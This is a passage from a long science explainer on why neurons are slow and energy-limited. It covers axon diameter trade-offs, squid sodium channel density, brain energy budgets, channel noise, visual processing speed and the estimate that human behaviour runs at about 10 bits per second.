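White matter makes up about 44 percent of the human cortex by volume. In a one-litre brain with that share, making every long axon 17 times as thick would expand the white matter from 0.44 to about 120 litres. The axons would then have to be longer to cross this larger brain, which would enlarge it further. If the brain becomes w times as wide, its volume in litres is w³ = 0.56 + 0.44 × 278 × w, so w is about 11 and the volume is about 1,350 litres. Signals would travel 17 times as fast but 11 times as far, so delays would fall by only a third.

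Thickening axons helps even less in grey matter, where the speed of thin bare axons grows only with the square root of their thickness. Suppose wiring fills a share φ of the tissue and all of it becomes 1 percent thicker. The tissue becomes 2φ/(3 − φ) percent wider, so signals have that much farther to travel, but they move half a percent faster. Delays are shortest when the two effects balance, which happens when 2φ/(3 − φ) = 1/2, or φ = 0.6. Axons and dendrites fill about 60 percent of grey matter, so the cortex seems to have nearly the best axon width for fast local signalling with the materials it has.

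Chklovskii (2003) applied a similar trade-off to the points where axons branch. A delay in the parent axon holds up the signals in all its branches, so the parent should be thicker than they are. If signal speed is proportional to diameter raised to the power ν, minimising a weighted sum of delay and volume gives d₀^(ν+2) = d₁^(ν+2) + d₂^(ν+2), where d₀ is the diameter of the parent and d₁ and d₂ are those of the branches. For myelinated axons ν is 1, so two equal branches should each be 79 percent as thick as their parent. Nobody knows how much weight delay should have relative to volume, but that ratio cancels out of the equation. Published measurements agreed with the equation reasonably well.

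Faster conduction also takes more energy in bare axons, because doubling the speed requires four times as much membrane, all of which has to charge at every spike. But a myelinated axon whose myelin thickens in proportion to its width has about the same capacitance per centimetre at any width, so a faster spike takes hardly any more energy.

Widening an axon does not always make it faster, though. In *Expansion of neurofilament medium C terminus increases axonal diameter* (2012), researchers widened axons without speeding up conduction, possibly because the myelin had not thickened to match. According to Castelfranco and Alcami's *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation* (2025), the mitochondria that supply an axon with energy also delay its spikes.

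### Channel density in the squid's giant axon

Adding sodium channels speeds up a spike only up to a certain density, beyond which more channels slow it down. Each channel lets in more current, but it also has charged parts that move when the voltage changes, and moving them takes up charge, as extra membrane capacitance would. In *The optimum density of sodium channels in an unmyelinated nerve* (1975), Hodgkin proposed that the channel density had evolved to give the highest speed.

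Later models did not support this prediction. In *Metabolic Energy Cost of Action Potential Velocity*, Crotty, Sangrey and Levy (2006) report that the predicted density is wrong by a factor of two in a simple model of the squid axon and by a factor of more than four in a more realistic one. The real axon has far fewer channels than it would need for the highest speed.

Crotty and colleagues suggested that evolution had instead minimised the energy needed to reach the speed the squid requires. They simulated an axon 10 centimetres long and varied its thickness and channel density together, so that spikes always travelled at 21.2 metres per second. For each version, they calculated how many ions the cell would have to pump back after a spike.

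Raising the voltage took the least energy at a thickness of 407 micrometres and a sodium conductance of 170 millisiemens per square centimetre. This conductance is proportional to channel density. The measured values are 476 micrometres and 120 to 130 millisiemens per square centimetre. Conductances from 140 to 220 need almost as little energy as the optimum. A slightly higher estimate of the channels' own capacitance, still within experimental error, moves the optimal conductance to 130.

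This fits much better than Hodgkin's proposal, but it covers only a third of the energy. A spike uses 12.6 nanojoules per centimetre, of which 4.2 go into raising the voltage. The other 8.4 are needed because some sodium enters while potassium leaves, and these two currents cancel electrically. Crotty and colleagues found no minimum for the total energy, which rises with channel density. The axon that needs the least energy to raise the voltage uses 13.4 nanojoules per centimetre in total, slightly more than the real one.

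In mammalian neurons, the sodium that enters during a spike is only about 25 percent above the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review. In the squid model, it is three times the minimum. Cells can therefore make spikes with far less energy than the squid's giant axon uses. The waste may matter little to the squid, which uses this axon for sudden escapes rather than constant signalling.

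### Why axons differ in width

The widest axons in the brain are nearly 100 times as thick as the thinnest. Differences in speed cannot account for all of this variation. Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, have axons about 1.6 micrometres thick. In rats, their signals travel only about 5 millimetres and arrive in half a millisecond, so thinner axons would add very little delay.

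*The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* cites a survey of 16 nerve tracts in five species that offers another explanation, which is that wider axons carry more information. In that survey, thicker axons usually fired more often. The climbing fibres that run alongside Purkinje axons are about 0.35 micrometres thick and fire about once per second, while Purkinje cells fire about 40 times per second. Axons from the balance organs average 2.9 micrometres thick and fire 60 to 80 times per second.

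High rates are an inefficient way to send information. If a neuron either fires or stays silent in each interval of length δt, with probability p = R·δt of firing at rate R, it can send at most −[p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)]/δt bits per second. With intervals of 1 millisecond, the results are:

| Firing rate | Most information per second | Per spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| 10 Hz | 81 bits | 8.1 bits |
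| 100 Hz | 469 bits | 4.7 bits |

When a neuron fires rarely, each spike carries more information because its timing is less predictable. To send twice as much information per second as it does at 10 hertz, a neuron has to fire at almost 24 hertz. If an axon's diameter is proportional to its firing rate, as the survey suggests, an axon that carries twice the information has more than four times the cross-sectional area. Several thin axons with low firing rates can therefore carry the same information in less space than one thick axon.

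The pattern does not hold everywhere. Firmin, Field and colleagues (2014), in *Axon diameters and conduction velocities in the macaque pyramidal tract*, measured axons that run from the monkey's cortex towards the spinal cord. The thickest had an inner diameter of 9.5 micrometres. At the ratio of rate to thickness in the balance nerve, an axon that thick would fire more than 200 times per second, but thick axons in this tract average about 12 during movement. These axons are long and help control the hands, so fast conduction is a more likely reason for their thickness than a high firing rate. Just over half the axons in the tract were thinner than 1 micrometre, and Firmin and colleagues think that electrical recordings probably miss these. Nobody yet knows whether their firing rates fit the pattern.

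### How thin an axon can be

Thinner axons would save resources, but ion channels sometimes open at random, which limits how thin an axon can be. In a thick axon, the current through one open channel spreads out and has almost no effect, but in a very thin one it can set off a false spike.

The effect follows from the resistance that a channel's current meets. For a long axon of diameter d, this is √(Rm·Ri)/(π·d^1.5), where Rm and Ri again stand for the resistance of the membrane and the core. If Rm is 2 ohm-square-metres and Ri is 1 ohm-metre, a single sodium channel with a conductance of 20 picosiemens can raise the voltage by about 1 millivolt in an axon 1 micrometre thick. In an axon 0.1 micrometres thick, the same channel can raise the voltage by about 25 millivolts, which can reach a typical threshold if the channel stays open long enough.

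Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, simulated axons between 0.025 and 3 micrometres thick and let every ion channel open and shut at random. In 1-millimetre-long axons thinner than 0.1 micrometres, single channels triggered more than five false spikes per second. Halving or doubling the channel density made little difference. The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres thick.

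Faisal and Laughlin later extended the work with John White. *Axon size matters*, a journal's summary of their study, reports that in models of both rat and squid axons, the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the axons become thinner. Milder effects already appear in wider axons. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* finds that axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres conduct reliably, but in thinner ones random channel openings shift the timing of spikes by around 0.1 milliseconds over half a millimetre.

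This limit on how thin an axon can be is a substrate limit in the strict sense, because it depends on the proteins that cells use. If each channel passed half as much current, axons could be about 37 percent thinner. A metal wire has no such channels and can be narrower than 0.1 micrometres without producing false pulses.

### Energy budgets and the average firing rate

In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how much energy a rat's grey matter uses for each step in signalling. They counted the ions that cross the membrane and the molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, needed to pump them back. Harris, Jolivet and Attwell later revised the estimates. Both versions assume an average of 4 spikes per second.

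| Use of signalling energy | 2001 budget | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 22% |
| Currents in receiving neurons | 34% | about 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Other, mainly transmitter and calcium | 6% | about 8% |

There were two reasons to revise the first energy budget. *Synapses* explains that it was based on squid spikes, which waste energy. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, it also probably assumed too low a release probability and so underestimated the energy synapses use. The newer *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that these budgets still underestimate the energy used to recycle vesicles, so synapses' share may be even larger.

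The revised figures can be used to estimate how much energy faster firing would take. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* puts signalling at nearly 75 percent of the energy that grey matter uses. Every item in the table except maintaining the resting voltage uses more energy as the firing rate rises, so at 4 hertz about 60 percent of all the energy depends on firing. If every neuron fired at 200 hertz, the brain would use about 30 times as much energy as it does at 4 hertz. For a human brain, that would be about 600 watts, six times what the whole body uses at rest.

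Human neurons may not have enough energy to average even 4 hertz. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* cites Peter Lennie's estimate that one spike in the human cortex, including its effects on other cells, uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. At 50 kilojoules per mole, the figure Crotty and colleagues use, this is 0.2 nanojoules. The cortex uses about half of the brain's 20 watts, or 0.5 nanowatts for each of its roughly 20 billion neurons. If 52 percent of that goes to signalling, as work by Lennie and by Attwell and Laughlin suggests, neurons can fire 1.3 times per second on average. Cells also lose about half the energy in their food when they make ATP, so the limit is closer to 0.7 times per second.

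Such estimates are rough. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a figure of 119 million ATP molecules to produce one rodent spike, excluding the spike's effects on other cells. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* gives 384 million, 85 percent of which is used to carry the spike along the axon.

A low firing rate may also be the most energy-efficient. As Crotty and colleagues recount, Levy and Baxter showed in 1996 that the rate that conveys the most information per unit of energy is much lower than the rate that conveys the most information, and closer to the rates of real neurons. A simple version of the argument uses the formula for information given above. If a spike uses r times as much energy as keeping the neuron alive for one interval, information per unit of energy is greatest when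 p = (1 − p)^(1+r).

In the revised energy budget, one spike uses as much energy as 375 milliseconds of upkeep, so r is 375 for intervals of 1 millisecond. The best rate is then about 12 hertz, or about 7 hertz if other neurons can tell the timing of a spike only to within 10 milliseconds. If spikes used no energy, the best rates would be 500 hertz in the first case and 50 hertz in the second. The model therefore explains most of the gap between how fast neurons can fire and how fast they usually do, but real average rates are still several times lower than its optimum.

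### Cannell's explanation of slowness

*Brain Efficiency* explains the brain's overall slowness in terms of energy. Cannell considers a brain-like computer that uses 10 watts at a top rate of 1 kilohertz, and assumes that its power use is proportional to its speed. The same machine would use 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. With a surface of 0.01 square metres, the megahertz version would give off about as much heat per unit area as a graphics chip. The gigahertz version would be hotter than the surface of the sun if it could cool only by radiation.

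Cannell adds that running slowly leaves enough power for a large memory. A fixed amount of power can support many synapses that are each used rarely, or a few that are used often. Cannell thinks having many is better for a machine that learns, since it has to store what it observes over a lifetime.

The calculation assumes that the energy per operation is already close to its minimum, since otherwise a faster machine could save energy elsewhere. This was the main point in dispute between Cannell and the essay's critics. The calculation also assumes that the machine keeps the same size and number of synapses, and that it stays as active in each faster cycle as it was before. The last assumption matters because a brain that finished each thought in a thousandth of the time and then rested would use no more energy per day.

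This last assumption matters most, because energy limits throughput far more directly than it limits latency. The energy a spike uses depends on how many ions cross the membrane, and that number need not rise if they cross faster. It could even fall, because a briefer spike leaves less time for sodium and potassium currents to cancel each other. A neuron could fire once per second and still respond within a microsecond, if its parts were fast enough.

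With all its sodium channels open, the membrane of the squid axon would charge in about 8 microseconds, which is its capacitance (1 microfarad per square centimetre) divided by its conductance (120 millisiemens per square centimetre). But in the equations Crotty and colleagues use, at 18.5 degrees Celsius, each sodium channel gate takes around 60 to 130 microseconds to respond, and three gates have to open in each channel. Even if the gates opened instantly, charging the membrane would take about 16,000 cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock.

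Cannell also does not think low voltage keeps neurons slow, and estimates that transistors running at the brain's voltages could still switch at megahertz rates. The energy argument therefore gives a good reason for the low average firing rate, and perhaps for why much faster parts would have had little evolutionary advantage, but it does not explain why the parts are slow.

### What each extra bit costs

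Channels open at random, which also limits precision. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, show that the relative variation of a current shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of channels. This is the same rule that Cannell's charged particles follow, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many channels and about four times as much energy.

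If each channel is open half the time, a neuron that represents a quantity by the size of a current needs about 256 channels for 4 bits, 65,000 for 8 bits and 17 million for 12 bits. A digital circuit can represent the same quantities on 4, 8 or 12 wires, each carrying only a 0 or a 1. Rahul Sarpeshkar set out this contrast in 1998. Analogue computing is more efficient at low precision because one physical process can add or multiply whole quantities, but digital computing is more efficient at high precision. *Brain Efficiency* puts the crossover for multiplication near 8 bits.

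Very low precision is also inefficient, since a cell uses energy even when it signals nothing. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) modelled signals produced by sodium and potassium channels and found that a particular number of channels gives the most information per unit of energy. This number depends on the cell's fixed energy use and on how noisy its input is.

For example, suppose N channels carry ½·log₂(1 + N) bits and the cell's upkeep uses as much energy as running 100 channels. The cell then gets the most bits per unit of energy with 37 channels, which carry 2.6 bits. If upkeep takes ten times as much energy, the best number rises to 225, but they carry only 3.9 bits. Using much more energy thus adds little precision. Extra noise in the input would make more channels even less worthwhile, so cells with noisy inputs have good reason to be noisy themselves.

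### Why failed releases can save energy

Levy and Baxter argued in 2002 that synapses that fail to transmit four out of five spikes can make the brain more efficient. Their argument depends on the receiving neuron having many inputs. By the formula above, an input that fires at 4 hertz can carry up to 38 bits per second, so 1,000 such inputs can carry up to 38,000 bits per second in total. A receiving neuron that also fires at 4 hertz can pass on at most 38 bits per second. Almost all of the incoming information would be lost anyway, so there is little point in using energy to transmit every spike.

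Suppose the neuron needs only the total number of spikes from its inputs, and the spikes arrive independently. In one second it should receive about 4,000, with a random variation of 1.6 percent. If each synapse transmits only a fifth of them, the neuron receives about 800, with a variation of 3.5 percent. It loses a little over one bit of precision and saves four-fifths of the energy used for transmission.

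In the revised budget, currents in the receiving neurons use half of the signalling energy. If that share applies at a release probability of 0.2, raising the probability to 1 would multiply the energy used by these currents by five and triple the total signalling energy. The gain in information would be about one bit in six.

Transmission failures would not help a neuron that depended on a single input. If a synapse receiving spikes at 4 hertz transmits a fifth of them, it keeps only about 17 percent of the information, so the information falls slightly faster than the energy used for transmission. This fits the high reliability of the calyx of Held, a giant synapse that has to carry the signal alone.

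### Mice with less food

If precision takes energy, a brain short of food might save energy by becoming less precise. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) tested this in male mice. For two to three weeks, one group ate freely and the other got so little food that its weight fell to 85 percent of normal. Both groups could eat their fill shortly before the recordings, so any difference came from the long shortage rather than momentary hunger.

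The researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while awake mice watched films of natural scenes. In the underfed mice, the excitatory currents and the energy needed to pump the ions back were both 29 percent smaller, but the neurons fired as often as before. To check the saving, the team blocked ATP production in the visual cortex and tracked the remaining ATP with a fluorescent sensor. The remaining ATP fell more slowly in the underfed mice.

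The currents shrank because each AMPA receptor let through less charge. The neurons compensated for this. Their electrical resistance rose by 22 percent, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the spiking threshold. But these changes also amplified random fluctuations, so weak inputs set off spikes more often.

Neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. In the underfed mice, these neurons responded to a 32 percent wider range of angles. A computer program could still use the neurons' activity to tell apart scenes from quite different places, but it did worse with similar scenes from the same place. The mice were also tested in a water maze, where they had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The underfed mice did as well as the others when the stripes differed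 by 10 degrees, but clearly worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees the groups did not differ significantly.

The trigger seems to be a fall in leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Ten days of leptin restored normal precision in the underfed mice, even though they stayed on their diet. Food restriction affected female mice much less. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, had to cut the females' food more sharply to produce the same weight loss, yet the females' leptin fell by only 28 percent, compared with 72 percent in males. Energy use in the visual cortex fell by 12 percent in females and 24 percent in males, and the neurons' selectivity for angles fell by 13 and 27 percent. None of the changes in females was statistically significant, though a smaller effect remains possible.

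These experiments are the most direct evidence that the cortex uses energy to be precise and can adjust how precise it is. In *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, a model network also works best on scarce energy when its synapses are weakened. In the mice, however, the extra noise came from inside the neurons, not from the weaker receptors. The trade-off also does not prove that the normal state is close to the best that cells can do, since a badly designed machine would also work less well on less power.

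### Which values the models predict

| Quantity | What the model optimises | Model's value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wiring in grey matter | short delays | 60% | about 60% |
| Thinnest axon | few false spikes | 0.1 micrometres | 0.1 micrometres |
| Sodium conductance in the squid axon | speed | 2 to more than 4 times the measured value | 120–130 mS/cm² |
| Sodium conductance in the squid axon | energy of the rising phase | 130–170 mS/cm² | 120–130 mS/cm² |
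| Average firing rate | information per unit of energy | 7–12 Hz | from under 1 to a few Hz |

The wiring share and the thinnest axon are the strongest results, because neither calculation contains a number that could be adjusted to get the right answer. Anatomists already knew both values, so the results were not strictly predictions. Padamsey and colleagues came closer to a prediction in their mouse experiment. They put the measured voltage fluctuations into a simple model, which gave a 36 percent wider response to angles, compared with the 32 percent they had measured.

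Models of how much information a neuron transmits are less certain. *An Optimum Principle Predicts the Distribution of Axon Diameters* notes that published estimates range from 0.3 to 4,000 bits per second, depending on the code the neuron is assumed to use.

Theorists can also choose what they think evolution optimised. Models best match the squid axon's sodium channels when they assume it was the energy used in the spike's rising phase. *Optimization of the leak conductance in the squid giant axon* finds that the membrane's leakiness is close to the value that allows the highest firing rate. But the real axon fires only once when it receives a steady current. According to Crotty and colleagues, less leak would also make spikes faster and use less energy. If theorists try enough goals, some will match the measurements by chance.

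Kim, McKinnon and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory Evolution and Voltage-Gated Ion Channel Expression in Squid Axon*, explain the number of channels without assuming that evolution optimized it for speed or energy. Most mutations in the DNA that controls a gene make the gene less active. In their simulation, 90 percent of mutations lowered the number of channels, and animals whose axons could not conduct a spike left no offspring. The number of channels fell over about 3,000 generations, until further losses would have made too many axons fail.

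With some random variation between individuals, the simulated squid ended up with about as many sodium channels as real squid. Kim and colleagues adjusted the amount of variation to get this match, but kept it within the range found in real animals. Their model shows that evolution can make neurons economical without selecting for economy. A neuron may have few channels simply because mutations keep removing them until the axon barely works.

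## Timing experiments on how many steps the brain takes

Because neurons are slow, the brain can do quick tasks only in a short series of steps. The human visual system takes about 150 milliseconds to spot an animal in a photograph, enough time for roughly ten stages of neurons, one after another. This could mean that the brain's procedures are very efficient, or that it saves time by using a huge number of cells. In longer tasks such as typing, people produce only about 10 bits of relevant information per second, and slow neurons explain only part of that low rate.

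### The 100-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the speed of neurons to limit how many consecutive steps a theory of the mind could assume. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and fire, and people perform many complex tasks within a few hundred milliseconds. If a task takes 500 milliseconds and each step takes at least 5, the brain can take at most 100 steps in sequence. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps, so Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must rely on many simple units working at once. The researchers who revived artificial neural networks in the 1980s adopted this "100-step" rule as a constraint on their models.

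The rule limits the number of steps the brain can take in sequence, but not the total amount of work. At the rates given earlier, 35 to 350 trillion spikes arrive at synapses during the same half-second. The rule also applies only to quick tasks. A person who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. Von Neumann had already argued for short chains of steps because errors grow in long calculations with imprecise parts.

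The figure of 100 is rough. Reaction times include the time signals take to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the muscles, which leaves less time for other steps. But some neurons, such as those in the hearing pathway, respond in about a millisecond, so a chain of them could fit several times as many steps into the same time. A neuron's dendrites may also combine signals locally before the cell fires, in which case one step computes more than a simple sum.

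### Spotting animals in photographs

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, separated the time needed to see from the time needed to move. They flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds, too briefly for people to move their eyes around the picture. Participants had to respond only if the picture contained an animal. They were right 94 percent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

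Electrodes on the scalp recorded the combined electrical activity of many neurons. The researchers averaged the recordings separately for pictures with and without animals. Starting about 150 milliseconds after the flash, the two averages differed sharply over the front of the head. By then, the brain had processed the pictures far enough to respond differently to the two kinds. Completing the decision and moving took the remaining 300 milliseconds or so.

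A signal passes through about ten stages of neurons between the eye and the part of the temporal lobe that responds to whole objects. If this takes 150 milliseconds, each stage has about 15, including the time spikes need to travel. A neuron firing at 100 hertz produces only one or two spikes in that time, too few to give an accurate measure of its firing rate, so the next stage has to use the first spikes from many cells. Signals also have little time to go back and forth between areas, so Thorpe and his co-authors argued that the processing must run mostly in one direction, from the eye forwards.

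An early difference in brain activity could come from simple features that many animal pictures share, such as colours or textures, rather than from recognition. But people can look towards an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds, and simple differences between the pictures do not account for such fast eye movements.

Practice does not seem to shorten the process. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the number of stages cannot be reduced. This is good evidence about the human visual system, but three weeks of practice would be unlikely to remove a whole brain area from the pathway, even if a better design could do without it.

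The brain takes longer to recognise some images. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues looked for pictures that monkeys and people could recognise but artificial networks that pass signals in only one direction could not. They recorded from neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the object pathway. The object could be identified from these neurons' activity about 30 milliseconds later for the hard pictures than for pictures that were easy for both the animals and the networks. That is enough time for signals to pass through two or three more stages, or to loop back through earlier ones.

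The one-directional networks also predicted this late activity poorly. Networks with feedback loops did better, and so did one-directional networks with many more layers. A loop adds steps without adding neurons, because the same neurons can carry out several steps in turn. Kar and James DiCarlo later used a drug to silence part of the monkeys' frontal cortex. This worsened both recognition and the late activity, especially for pictures that normally took longer, which is more direct evidence that feedback matters. The ten-stage chain is therefore enough for a quick judgement about a clear picture, but the brain takes extra steps when they help.

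### Few steps or many cells

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell infers from reaction times that the brain's circuits use close to the fewest sequential steps possible. People complete complex visual tasks in about 100 milliseconds to a second. Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds for each step from one group of neurons to the next, which gives a dozen to a hundred steps. The cortex uses similar circuits for vision, hearing and other tasks, so Cannell takes efficiency in vision as evidence that the brain is efficient in general. If that is right, no machine could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

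The timings show that the brain uses few steps, but not that this is close to the minimum, because nobody knows how few steps recognition requires. With no limit on the number of cells, two layers are enough to answer any yes-or-no question about a fixed set of on-or-off inputs. The first layer has one detector for every input pattern that should produce a "yes", and the second layer responds if any detector does.

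This can take an enormous number of parts. For example, a two-layer circuit of this kind needs 537 million detectors to report whether an odd number of 30 inputs are on. A tree of 29 logic gates, each comparing two signals, can do the same in five layers. Cells that compare the number of active inputs with different thresholds could solve this problem in two layers with about 31 cells, so the trade-off between depth and size also depends on what each part can do. Depth is of little use for judging a circuit unless its size is also given. Cannell treats size separately and finds it harder to judge.

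A commenter on the essay illustrated the trade-off with the sine function. Someone who has to calculate a sine in 2 clock cycles must store the answers in a giant lookup table. With 10 cycles, a smaller one might be enough, and with 200, a short program can do it without one. The table below shows the trade-off for angles up to 90 degrees and answers accurate to about 1 part in 17 million, or 24 bits.

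| Method | Steps in sequence | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| One table with every answer | 1 | 16.8 million |
| Four small tables, then two multiplications at once and an addition | 3 | 16,384 |
| A formula: x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, with six terms | 12 | 5 |

The second method splits the angle into a coarse part a and a fine part b, then uses the rule sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b. This takes two extra steps but needs only about a thousandth of the memory.

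Tables are more practical at low precision. If answers only need to be right to 1 part in 100, about the best that Luo expects of firing rates, a table of sines needs only about 100 entries. But at that precision a table for a function of two quantities needs 10,000 entries, and one for ten quantities needs 10^20. No brain could recognise pictures by storing an answer for each possible pattern of light, so the visual system must do a good deal of computation. It could still use far more cells than a slower procedure with more steps in sequence would.

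The same commenter pointed out that evolution could not have discovered a method of recognising images that needed 1,000 steps in sequence, even if it took far fewer operations in total. At 10 milliseconds per step, each image would take 10 seconds. A 2-gigahertz chip that needed ten cycles per step would take 5 microseconds. The commenter conceded that so many steps might not help with images, but suggested that some kinds of reasoning or planning might benefit from a small, fast serial processor attached to a large parallel one.

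Cannell replied that the usual operation counts ignore the energy needed to fetch data. In a flat memory, the distance to a stored number grows with the square root of the memory's size, so a serial machine that often reads from a large memory spends much of its energy moving data along wires. Synapses avoid this because they store their weights where they use them. This is a good argument that parallel designs save energy when a task needs a large memory, but it does not apply to procedures that need little memory and many steps, like the formula for the sine.

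### Calculations that resist being split up

Many calculations are easy to split into parts that can be done at the same time. Adding 1,000 numbers one by one takes 999 steps, but grouping them into pairs, adding all the pairs at once, and repeating this with the results takes 10. Other calculations seem to need a long chain of steps, because each step uses the result of the one before.

In repeated squaring, for example, one squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and does the same to the result a million times. Unless one knows the factors of the divisor, there is no known way to finish much sooner than by doing the squarings in order. Cryptographers use this to lock a message for a chosen length of time. A million steps at 10 milliseconds each would take almost three hours, while a processor can finish in seconds.

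Simulations have a similar problem. A weather model can update all places at once, but it has to calculate the weather at noon before the weather at one o'clock. Working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit also seems to require going through it layer by layer. Computer scientists expect, but have not proved, that no fast parallel method works for every circuit.

If 5 percent of a program's work has to happen in order, even unlimited parallel processors can make it at most 20 times faster. Cannell accepts that the brain's circuits are probably inefficient at some tasks that became important only recently, such as multiplying large numbers. The case that they are efficient is much stronger for image recognition, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years.

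### Ten bits per second

Timing single judgements doesn't show how much a person can do over minutes or hours. Psychologists began to measure this soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, William Hick found in 1952 that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, so each doubling adds one bit and about the same delay. Paul Fitts then measured a similar steady rate for aimed movements.

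In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister compared such measurements across many tasks and found that people process about 10 bits per second. They measured the uncertainty about a person's next action as H = −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action, and then subtracted variation that makes no difference to the task.

A skilled typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard or how long they press each key. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained the 10 bits as a choice among about 1,000 (2^10) strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second.

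Finger speed might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate seeing from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards, 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds.

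| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 5 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects for half a second | 30–50 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

The rates span a factor of ten, and some are uncertain. Zheng and Meister estimate about 7 bits per second for the best Tetris players, but their inputs, 36 possible placements and 3 to 4 pieces per second, work out to 16 to 21. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues found a limit of only 3 to 4 bits per second for the process that selects what reaches conscious attention. They varied how unpredictable the stimuli were and how long participants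 saw them, then estimated the limit from participants' accuracy.

Zheng and Meister estimate the sensory input to one eye by multiplying 270 bits per second for each cone, the cells that detect light in daytime, by 6 million cones. The result is 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. They put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *The restless brain* gives much lower figures, with a million bits per second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex. On those figures, most of the reduction happens before the signal reaches the cortex.

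Recognition also consists of a large reduction in information. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an artificial network that sorts images of 1.2 million bits into 1,000 categories. It reduces each image to 10 bits, a factor of 120,000, regardless of how fast it runs.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimated information rate of speech depends on the unit counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister note that the higher figure ignores much of the redundancy in language.

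A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out what people do without thinking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei made this point about standing and walking in The New York Times (2024), though he agreed with the estimate for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. It assumes 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, sampled 10 times per second, which gives 14 × 10 × log₂ 10.

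That calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others, but joints move together, and a knee cannot jump to any position within a tenth of a second. If the previous posture leaves only two likely positions for each joint, the figure falls to 140 bits per second. Keeping one's balance probably still takes more than 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate of 10 bits per second covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, so a blink between keystrokes does not count. The estimate is best read as the rate of deliberate, task-relevant choices, and is far too low for the nervous system as a whole.

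People might also learn from what they see without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister respond with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains adapted fully to seeing edges within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this estimate covers only one simple statistic and does not measure how much an animal learns about particular objects and places.

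The answer affects estimates of how much data the brain learns from. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years, which would mean that people learn from remarkably little data. Cannell instead counts compressed sensory input and gets about 10^15 bits per lifetime, or 125,000 gigabytes, which is about as many bits as a person's synapses can hold.

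### Whether slow neurons explain the low rate

Zheng and Meister reject the idea that slow or noisy neurons explain the gap in information rate between sensory input and behaviour. A spike typically carries about 2 bits, so a single cortical neuron firing a few times per second transmits about as much information as a whole person's behaviour does in the same time. Some single neurons in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two visual stimuli as precisely as the monkey can. The eye and the visual cortex also consist of neurons, yet they handle far higher information rates than behaviour does.

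Parallel processing accounts for much of the difference. The retina sends a million signals at once, but people make deliberate decisions one at a time. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the difference would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each.

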